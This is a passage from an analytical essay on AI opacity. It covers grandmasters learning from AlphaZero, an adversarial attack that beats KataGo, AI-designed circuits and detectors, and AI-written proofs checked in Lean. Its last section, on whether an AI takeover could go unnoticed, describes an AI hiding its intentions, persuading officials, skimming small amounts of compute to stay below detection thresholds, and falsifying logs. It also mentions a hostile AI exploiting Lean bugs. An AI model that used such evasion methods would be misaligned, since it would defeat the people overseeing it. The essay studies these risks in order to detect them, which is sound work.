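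The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The eight probably count as better work, though some of the gains may be luck, since each concept had only four puzzles. The other five are opaque, but for now anyone with a strong chess program can check that the moves are good. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might have learned more with unlimited time or a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero.

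These results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another version of AlphaZero had been able to learn in a test. The discarded concepts, 97.6% of the total, must include ideas that people already had, and patterns that fitted a single position and were no use elsewhere. They may also include deep ideas that the version being taught was too weak to learn, and nobody knows how many. Passing the test didn't guarantee that a human could learn the concept. The method would also have missed any idea that the network didn't store as a simple weighted sum.

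### Move 37 and what came after it

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally avoided such moves so early because they seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo, which had learned to predict human moves, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play this one, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Commentators were astonished, and some wondered if the move was a mistake.

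AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence that move 37 was good, since players often win despite a bad move. Professionals could learn more by trying similar ideas in their own games and, from 2017, by testing them with programs that anyone could download. They came to see the move as a trade of territory at the side for influence in the centre. Manheim wasn't sure whether the move was impossible to understand in the terms experts use or was just a new style that people could absorb by rethinking the game. The second now looks right. Move 37 was opaque but checkable when AlphaGo played it, and within a few years it was simply better work that experts could understand.

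Measurements of human play show a similar pattern. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, cites research by Choi and colleagues on the quality of moves in Go. Quality had been fairly stable until a free program of AlphaGo's type appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. A player makes more than a hundred moves in a typical game, so small gains per move add up.

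Shin and colleagues found that Korean players who were doing military service and had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the programs were responsible.

Players might still have been copying moves they didn't understand. *Hybrid social learning* describes a study that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. People's choices matched the program's more and more often, with a steep rise after 2017, as copying would produce. But Shin and colleagues also found that after AI arrived, players who made more novel moves tended to make better ones. Memorised answers don't help once an opponent does something unexpected, so this is some evidence that players understood the moves.

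Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect. In more than 118,000 human games since 1600, AI caused only a modest and short-lived change in how players open. The difference may be because he concentrated on the first two moves, where players have few sensible choices and centuries of experience, whereas AlphaGo's surprising move was move 37.

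People still have not caught up with the machines. After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that not one human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that a few months later, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten Ke. Professionals have absorbed many of the machines' ideas, but they would still lose nearly every game if they played normal Go.

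### A flaw that people can exploit

KataGo is a Go program that is much stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the attacker.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. A human would see the danger and could easily escape. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often drops only one move before the attacker captures the ring. More calculation helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

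One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then tried its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone.

This attack is a clear case of better work, because a machine discovered it and people could learn it from examples. It also shows a weakness in judging opaque work by its results. KataGo had an excellent record, and professionals had used it for years to analyse their games. That record was good evidence of how KataGo would play against opponents who were trying to play well, but no evidence of how it would play against an opponent looking for a blind spot.

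The flaw was difficult to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues let the attacker adapt, it won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same trick, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. They then put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. A new attacker still beat it in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. A program built on a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

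Training a superhuman system on its known mistakes doesn't reliably remove the unknown ones. That might give people some hope against a hostile AI, but the conditions favoured the researchers. They could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and the copy never changed or learned from its defeats. Even then, they needed a machine to discover the flaw.

### Designs that work before anyone can explain them

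Engineers have also encountered designs that work for reasons they can't identify. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip that software can rewire, and let a program evolve the wiring. The program began with 50 random circuits, tested each on the real chip, kept the best ones, mixed and altered their settings, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations.

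The small part of the chip that he used had 1,800 bits of settings, so there were $2^{1800}$ possible circuits, a number with more than 500 digits. The program tried about 250,000 and found one that worked almost perfectly. Manheim's two options leave out this kind of search, which uses neither exhaustive calculation nor anything like insight.

Anyone with the chip and two tones could test whether the circuit could tell them apart, but Thompson couldn't explain how it worked. It had no clock, which engineers would normally use to time a sound wave. A few parts had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. About three years later, he and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour.

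The tests also had to cover the right conditions. The circuit became unreliable when the temperature moved far from the range in which it had evolved, or when Thompson loaded the same settings into a different part of the chip, because it depended on physical quirks of one piece of silicon. A customer who tested it only in Thompson's laboratory would not have discovered these failures.

More recent designs for radio chips are less fragile. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton and Uday Khankhoje at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip would affect radio signals. The network predicts this almost instantly, so a search program can try huge numbers of patterns, including irregular ones that look random and no engineer would draw. The team had some of the designs made into chips, which performed well. Sengupta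 said that humans can't really understand the shapes, but that people still had to correct faults in some designs.

Engineers can check the design of such a chip before making it, using an ordinary simulator that solves the equations of electromagnetism, and any well-equipped radio laboratory can measure the finished chip. They therefore don't have to trust the neural network. They lack a short account of why one arrangement of metal works better than another, and nobody seems to have produced one since. The chips may well stay unexplained, because a company that can measure a chip in an afternoon has little reason to spend years working out why it works.

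Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a search program to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from violent events such as colliding black holes. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down long tunnels and compare them when they return. The program could combine mirrors, lasers and other parts in almost any arrangement. In 2025 the team published 50 designs that did better in simulations than physicists' own best plans for the next generation of detectors.

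At first the designs looked incomprehensible to Adhikari, who had worked on such detectors for decades. He and his colleagues spent months working out how one of them worked. It sent the light around an extra ring, several kilometres in length, before measuring it, which reduced noise from quantum effects. Russian physicists had described the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried to build it. That design now counts as better work, and physicists can use its main idea in other detectors. The designs that nobody has explained remain opaque but checkable.

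So far, however, physicists have tested the designs only in simulation. A full test would mean building a detector, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. If it performed worse than predicted, it would waste money but harm nobody. The simulations are good evidence because physicists understand the behaviour of light and mirrors very well, but a simulation covers only what its programmers thought to include. A simulation of the wiring in Adrian Thompson's circuit, for example, would have left out the quirks of the silicon that made it work.

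## Do mathematicians understand the proofs AI systems produced in 2026?

Mathematicians understand some of these proofs well enough to explain them to graduate students. In other cases they know that a theorem is true but not why, and for many AI-written proofs they don't yet know whether the theorem is true. Mathematics is a good place to see how far understanding can lag behind checking, because checking a proof doesn't require expensive experiments.

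### Proofs that people checked themselves

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about $2n$ such pairs, and cleverer arrangements give slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

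An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). The model built better arrangements using tools from algebraic number theory, which studies generalisations of the whole numbers. Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument, and many in the field thought the method novel enough for a top journal.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture said that a map built from polynomials never sends two points to the same place if it scales volume by the same factor everywhere. Claude found a three-dimensional map that meets this condition but sends two points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can check that the factor is constant and that the two points land in the same place. Liu reports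 that researchers verified the example with a proof-checking program within a day, and that the mathematician Terence Tao explained it.

Both results are better work, since people could follow them once they saw them. The nine mathematicians could hardly have verified the Erdős argument without understanding it. But if a program checks a proof, people can learn that it is correct without understanding it.

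### What a Lean check establishes

In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. If it finds no error, and the file contains no extra axioms or unfinished gaps, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of the proof's length or its author's honesty. Lean itself could contain a bug, but a commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, thought that bugs mattered only in examples designed to exploit them. That is less reassuring if the proof comes from a hostile AI, which could design it to exploit a bug.

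People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches its author's claim. Lean's subtraction of whole numbers stops at zero, for example, so $3 - 5 = 0$. A valid Lean proof could therefore show that two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A mistake in a definition can also make a theorem empty. If no object satisfies the definition of a "smooth flow", every statement that begins "all smooth flows" is true.

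Checking that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean is usually much less work than reading its proof, because people need to study only the statement and the definitions it uses. But they can do this and still have no idea why the theorem is true, so a Lean file can contain a correct proof that nobody understands.

Until recently, few mathematicians bothered with formal proofs because they took so long to write. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so a 166-page paper would take

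$$166 \times 40 \times 20 = 132{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

OpenAI's system took 17 hours to formalise a paper of that length. The comparison may overstate the system's speed, because 17 hours is elapsed time and many agents may have been working at once. Even so, formalising a proof can now be quicker than explaining it. Computational Complexity observes that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up properly.

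### The Navier-Stokes proof

The 166-page paper concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In suitable units they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = f + \Delta u - \nabla p - (u \cdot \nabla)u, \quad \operatorname{div} u = 0$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure and $f$ an external force such as gravity. The term $\Delta u$ is viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

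On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit. An internal system had constructed a smooth force that sets a resting fluid spinning in a vortex, which shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents working together had found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. A guess reported in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts the computing cost at about one million dollars, while NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives an estimate of six to ten million.

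It isn't clear that everyone will accept this as a solution to the prize problem. The official text gives four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would count. A and B say that flows without an external force always stay smooth. C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth force, and OpenAI claims to have proved both. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official text, as saying he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". But Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* says that most experts leave out the external force when they state the problem, and that the method may not work without it.

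OpenAI said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted whether its result met the terms. That is possible, but OpenAI was also in a dispute over credit, which would be another reason not to claim the prize.

The idea of using a force came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced similar breakdowns with forces that were not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge spent about a year extending their work with AI's help. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that used a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned to produce a more elegant version, but published hours before OpenAI because news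 of their progress had leaked.

OpenAI says that it started its project after hearing rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before the pair published it. Buckmaster told NPR that he suspects OpenAI knew more than it admits. Either way, mathematicians had already published a promising approach that the agents could build on.

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had learned little from the paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it was "not written for humans" and didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it might advance the field after serious rewriting. Both believed the proof was correct, and Gómez-Serrano said the consensus was based on the Lean code, which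 a computer can check.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof can be correct even if the written proof published with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example, the claim that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

They gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra a bad argument for this claim and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The argument factorised the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x = 0$, whereas the left side is $1$. The model produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The claim was true, but the original argument was still wrong.

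They then compared OpenAI's written Navier-Stokes proof with its Lean code. In one place, both use derivatives of a function to limit the size of a related function. The paper needs four more derivatives than the number it is trying to control, and the Lean code needs five. The paper's version of this step looks sound. It relies on the sum

$$\sum_{k \in \mathbb{Z}^2} \frac{1}{(1+|k|)^3}$$

being finite, where $k$ runs over the points of a square grid. The number of grid points at a distance of about $n$ from the centre is roughly proportional to $n$, so the sum behaves like $\sum 1/n^2$, which is finite. Since the Lean proof succeeds with five derivatives, the theorem doesn't need the stronger claim anyway.

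There is a larger mismatch in the part of the proof that deals with pressure. The Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method, and the paper's inequality can't easily be derived from it.

Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does prove the theorem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who studies the paper to understand the result therefore has to check its reasoning by hand.

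The study also includes a theorem that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Like the theorems about the limits of explanation, it rules out a method that works for every possible text, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper. GPT-6 Astra described each of the mismatches above in under four minutes once the researchers had told it where to look.

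### People explain the Navier-Stokes proof

Maynard and Gómez-Serrano gave their verdicts in September. By November, Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, had rewritten the proof to give a fuller account of it in two papers, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The papers aim to make the proof readable and claim no original mathematics.

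The proof starts with a collapsing swirl that almost satisfies the equations but lacks a certain transport of momentum within a ring-shaped region. The proof supplies this transport by adding small, rapidly oscillating pulses. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on a product of velocities, whose average can be nonzero. For example, the average of $\cos x$ over a full cycle is 0, while the average of $\cos^2 x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

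Doubling a pulse's height quadruples the momentum it carries, but no change of height can reverse the direction of that transport. The pulses can therefore supply the missing momentum only within a limited range of directions, and the swirl has to be designed to stay within that range. This leaves small errors, which can point in any direction. To correct them, the proof adds a much smaller pulse of height $b$ to a main pulse of height $a$, and the transport becomes proportional to

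$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$$

The middle term is negative when $b$ is, so small pulses can adjust the transport either way. Each round of corrections leaves a smaller error. In the end the only thing left over is a force that stays smooth even at the moment of breakdown, which occurs at time $t = 1$. Lei and Ren show that shortly before then the highest speed in the fluid is at least

$$c\,(1-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2}$$

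for some positive constants $c$ and $\delta$, with $\delta$ below $1/200$. Each time the remaining time shrinks a hundredfold, this guaranteed speed grows slightly more than tenfold.

Lei and Ren also changed the proof. They introduced a simpler model to explain the inner core of the swirl, matched all of the missing transport where OpenAI's paper matched only its leading part, and left out some intermediate pressure calculations. It would have been hard to make these changes without introducing errors if they had only paraphrased the text, so the changes are good evidence that they understood the proof. Other specialists will have to judge whether the new version is as readable as Lei and Ren hope. It isn't shorter, since the two papers together run to more than 280 pages.

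### The October manuscripts

In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which Liu describes as covering 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems. OpenAI released about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu helped build a checking system called OSVerify, in which one AI proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. He reports that it found mistakes the company's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. He picked this example as one of the system's successes, and mistakes in a proof are often easy to repair, so it doesn't show that the theorems are false.

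People understood the main idea of at least one of the manuscripts without being able to check the whole proof. It concerned the Falconer distance conjecture, which says that if a set of points in $d$-dimensional space has a fractal dimension above $d/2$, the distances between its points form a set of positive total length. In *On the proof of Falconer distance conjecture*, Inami, Li and colleagues (2026) said they couldn't verify OpenAI's proof line by line. Instead they took its main idea and wrote their own proof of about twenty pages for graduate-level readers. Rewriting an argument this way is roughly what people do when they understand something, and their version can be checked separately from the original.

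*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) gives a similar account of another problem solved in what Hollom calls a flurry of AI developments. The conjecture says that for any list of vectors of length at most 1, we can give each a plus or minus sign so that every coordinate of their sum stays within a fixed bound, however long the list is. Hollom explains an elementary proof and the reasons for its main steps.

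Researchers are also searching the manuscripts for reusable ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and listed the new lemmas and constructions in each. It reports using one lemma to go further than the manuscript it came from, but the proof is to appear in a separate paper. If the proof holds up, it will be evidence of the other half of understanding, being able to apply an idea elsewhere.

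### Proofs held back for experts

On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to another three famous problems, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle around while sweeping out as little area as possible, and mathematicians had previously proved it only for dimensions up to three.

Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles like the one about the wedding guests and the hotel. The hypothesis is that there is some $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs more than $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest puzzles with $n$ yes-or-no choices. A disproof wouldn't make these puzzles easy, because the time could still grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. OpenAI released the AI's output for both results, but nobody seems to have published a readable account of either yet.

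The remaining announcement concerned Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it, although the company's own mathematics advisory group called for its immediate release.

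Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the formal statement, in about a million lines of Lean code, matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia, disputes that the statement matches the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official text, which excludes proofs of existence by compactness alone. Such a proof takes a sequence of ever finer approximations and shows that some of them must approach a limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved existence only in this sense. The committee includes Arthur Jaffe, who helped to write the official text, so experts disagree about what the theorem establishes.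 Nobody doubts the Lean code, but running it again can't settle this disagreement.

The committee has since released the manuscript. Woit's later post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the manuscript "slop" and says that the committee, in assessing the pure Yang-Mills material, mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Other groups used AI agents to write accounts of the Lean code within hours of its release. These may be easier to read, but people will also have to check that each account matches the code.

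### Depth, length, exposition or secrecy

People may struggle to understand an AI's proof because its ideas are too deep for them, it is too long, the AI explained it badly, or the company withheld part of it. Only the first reason would suggest the kind of permanent limit on human understanding that interests Manheim.

Poor exposition seems to explain most of the trouble with the Navier-Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano complained about its presentation, and Lei and Ren made it less difficult by rewriting it at greater length. Bad exposition may be common in AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites studies that found them wordy, overly focused on local detail and more reliant on algebra than on geometric insight. In its own experiment, which used Euclid's geometry, different runs of AI models cited earlier results in similar ways, and their citations were nearly twice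 as similar to each other as to those in human proofs. This difference was more likely to appear in complex proofs, though nothing in Euclid is as complex as current research.

A proof can also be too long for a person to check, even when no step is difficult. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a finite number of cases, and a computer checked far more of them than anyone could by hand. Mathematicians argued for years about whether that was a proof. They now accept the theorem and understand the strategy, but nobody has found a proof that doesn't need a computer.

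The Yang-Mills proof may be a similar case. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, an approach that the physicist Edward Witten told Mint had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thought ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI mainly supplied skilled labour rather than an idea beyond human reach.

It is tempting to measure difficulty by the size of the Lean code, but these figures from Liu, Mint and *Numina Fuse* (2026) suggest that this doesn't work:

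| Result | Who found the proof | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes with a force | OpenAI's agents | 230,000 |
| Navier-Stokes without a force (claimed) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI | 600,000 |
| Kakeya in three dimensions | Human mathematicians | 650,000 |
| Yang-Mills existence | OpenAI's model | 1 million |
| Riemann hypothesis (claimed) | Alpöge, with Claude | 17 million |

The three-dimensional Kakeya proof, which people wrote and specialists can follow, took almost three times as much code to formalise as OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. The amount of code depends heavily on how many background results have to be formalised first.

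On 20 November, Alpöge announced the last result in the table, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are distributed, and is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as Lean code with a short explanatory note instead of an ordinary paper. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. On the same day, he and Buckmaster claimed to have shown that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down without an external force. If correct, that would remove the main doubt about the prize. However, according to Liu, nobody has independently checked the Navier-Stokes claim, and the numerical part of its proof has not been released.

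Secrecy is the easiest explanation to test, since it should stop mattering once the missing material is public. If specialists still can't explain the Yang-Mills proof after several years with the manuscript, secrecy was not the main obstacle.

Mathematicians could test whether a proof is too deep for people by asking those who have studied a good exposition what happens when the problem changes. For example, smooth two-dimensional flows never break down, so the Navier-Stokes argument must fail somewhere in two dimensions, and someone who understands it should be able to say where. The proof might be too deep for the best specialists if, with a clear text and plenty of time, they could verify every line but still not answer such questions, just as the child in Edward's chess example knows every word of the explanation but can't follow it.

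No proof from 2026 is known to be beyond human understanding, but this is weak evidence that none is. Mathematicians publish accounts of the proofs they manage to understand, so a proof that everyone who tried has failed to understand looks the same to outsiders as one that nobody has tried. To tell these apart, someone could pick twenty of OpenAI's 372 families at random, pay specialists to spend a year explaining them, and publish the failures along with the successes.

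## Could an AI takeover go unnoticed?

Parts of an AI takeover could go unnoticed, perhaps for months, but it would be much harder to hide all of it from everyone. An AI might hide its intention to take control, its method, its individual acts, or the resulting loss of human control.

People can notice some parts of a takeover and miss others, as a military coup shows. A colonel may plot for years without anyone outside his circle knowing his intention. On the night of the coup, people may see tanks near the parliament and mistake them for an exercise. By morning everybody knows the result, though historians may need decades to work out how the colonel won over the generals.

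Sometimes people don't notice that power has changed hands. After President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith and his doctor hid its severity for months. She decided which papers and visitors reached him, so she held part of the president's power without being elected and without voters knowing. Historians disagree about how much she decided herself. But she couldn't make other people cooperate, and the Senate still rejected the peace treaty on which Wilson had staked his presidency.

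Manheim wrote of a takeover "in ways that we cannot fathom", which describes a hidden method but doesn't imply that anything else about the takeover would be hidden.

### Losing a war without knowing how

Suppose that, in the imagined war between 16th-century Britain and the 21st-century United States, American missiles sink the Tudor fleet from beyond the horizon. No sailor could say what had hit the ships, but people on the shore would see them burn, and the queen would soon learn that the fleet was lost.

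Other weapons would be harder to recognise. If the Americans released a new disease, Tudor physicians would see people dying but would probably blame bad air or God's anger rather than an enemy. They would not notice a satellite photographing their harbours, because they had no instrument that could detect one.

An unfathomable method can therefore hide some acts, or who is responsible for them, but it is less effective at hiding who rules. To govern Britain, the Americans would have to collect taxes and give orders, which people must receive before they can obey them. The Americans could stay hidden only by ruling through the queen's own ministers, much as Edith Wilson worked through her husband's office.

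### Why a takeover might come as a surprise

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known argument that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would surprise people. He thought minds greater than ours would speed up progress so much that people would have to discard their models of the future. Science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, which he called "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the event that set off this change to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only adjusting a few settings.

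Vinge also doubted that people could keep such a mind locked up and safely examine its advice. He imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his keepers. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take

$$\frac{10 \times 365 \times 86{,}400}{10^6} \approx 315 \text{ seconds}$$

or a little over five minutes. Keepers who went to make tea would return to find that he had spent a decade planning, and some of his helpful advice might be designed to free him. Vinge called this only "weak superhumanity". A dog's mind running at that speed would still have a dog's thoughts, and he believed that a mind that was better as well as faster would be profoundly different.

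These are good reasons to expect hidden intentions and unforeseen methods, but weaker reasons to expect a hidden result, because people often notice things they failed to predict, such as earthquakes. Vinge himself expected years of visible signs beforehand, including machines replacing people in increasingly skilled jobs. He also thought the event might look as if all our machines had suddenly woken up. Faster thinking also wouldn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

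Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a powerful AI searches among options that people don't consider. They therefore can't foresee everything it might do, and might be watching the wrong things. Someone in the 13th century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then.

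Gwern made a suggestion about chess similar to Manheim's. Instead of playing good chess moves, a superintelligence playing on a real computer might make a few strange inputs that exploited a fault in the software and won the game at once. An opponent who had spent years preparing for every opening would lose before he could move a pawn, but he would still see that he had lost.

Defenders probably aren't guarding against an option they don't know exists, so an AI's first steps might well go unnoticed. How often this could happen depends on how well people understand the domain. Tic-tac-toe has no unknown options left, but Yudkowsky thought there might be many in human minds, which people understand poorly.

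### Taking over by talking

Manheim worried about social manipulation, among other things. He wondered whether a superintelligence could be good enough at it to "engineer arbitrary outcomes" in society. Such a takeover would be hard to spot because each act would be an ordinary conversation, and the people it persuaded would think they had made up their own minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current AI systems are. British volunteers rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters shifted opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated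 chat did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours practicing with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive.

These systems are superhuman persuaders, but for fairly ordinary reasons that people can understand. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders had told them more falsehoods.

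Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later. In a separate experiment, AI got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than an unrelated chat did, while professional fundraisers got them to give about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

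This is a long way from engineering arbitrary outcomes. Of the volunteers who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. Suppose an AI needs ten officials to approve a plan, all of them oppose it at first, and each is as easy to persuade as these volunteers. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is

$$0.48^{10} \approx 0.00065$$

or about one in 1,500. But if the AI needs only one of the ten, its chance of success is

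$$1 - 0.52^{10} \approx 0.999$$

An AI that needs one person to unlock a door is much better placed than one that needs to win over a whole cabinet. In both cases, about half of the officials would still be opposed, and any of them could report what the AI had asked for. Officials would probably be harder to persuade about security than volunteers are about ordinary policies, but a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than the systems in the study.

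### What control leaves behind

Persuasion alone wouldn't keep an AI in power if people decided to switch it off. AI systems would need computers, electricity, money and some means of force to control the world against people's wishes, and these all leave traces. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which satellites can detect and no amount of intelligence can make disappear. Weapons factories have suppliers and neighbours who could notice them, and every payment has a recipient who knows about it.

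An AI could leave fainter traces by taking a little from many places. One per cent of the capacity of a hundred data centres is worth as much as one whole data centre, yet each operator would see only a slight rise in use. Suppose use normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the AI takes an extra $\delta$ every day. The random variation in an $n$-day average is only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the theft exceeds it by a factor of three once

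$$n \ge \left(\frac{3\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 3% and $\delta$ is 1%, that takes 81 days. An operator who knew the normal level of use and carefully compared actual use with it would have good evidence of theft in less than three months. The normal level might be rising quickly, which would make the theft harder to see. If nobody checked, the evidence could go unnoticed in the records for years.

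An AI might also take control without building or stealing anything, if the people who run data centres, banks and armies came to rely on its advice. Control could then pass to it gradually and in plain sight. Or it might secretly gain access to important systems and not use that access at first. It could act whenever it chose, and people might not find out until it did.

### Traces that people see through machines

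The argument from traces assumes that people would see the traces accurately. But hardly anyone observes electricity or payments directly. Operators rely on screens, logs and summaries, which AI systems increasingly help produce. If an AI could alter the figures, it could control what the operator who averaged 81 days of data concluded from them.

It is much harder to alter many independent records so that they all agree. To hide a data centre's electricity use, an AI might have to change the operator's figures, the power company's bills, the power station's fuel purchases and satellite images of the heat the building gives off. An engineer could still go to the building and read a mechanical meter.

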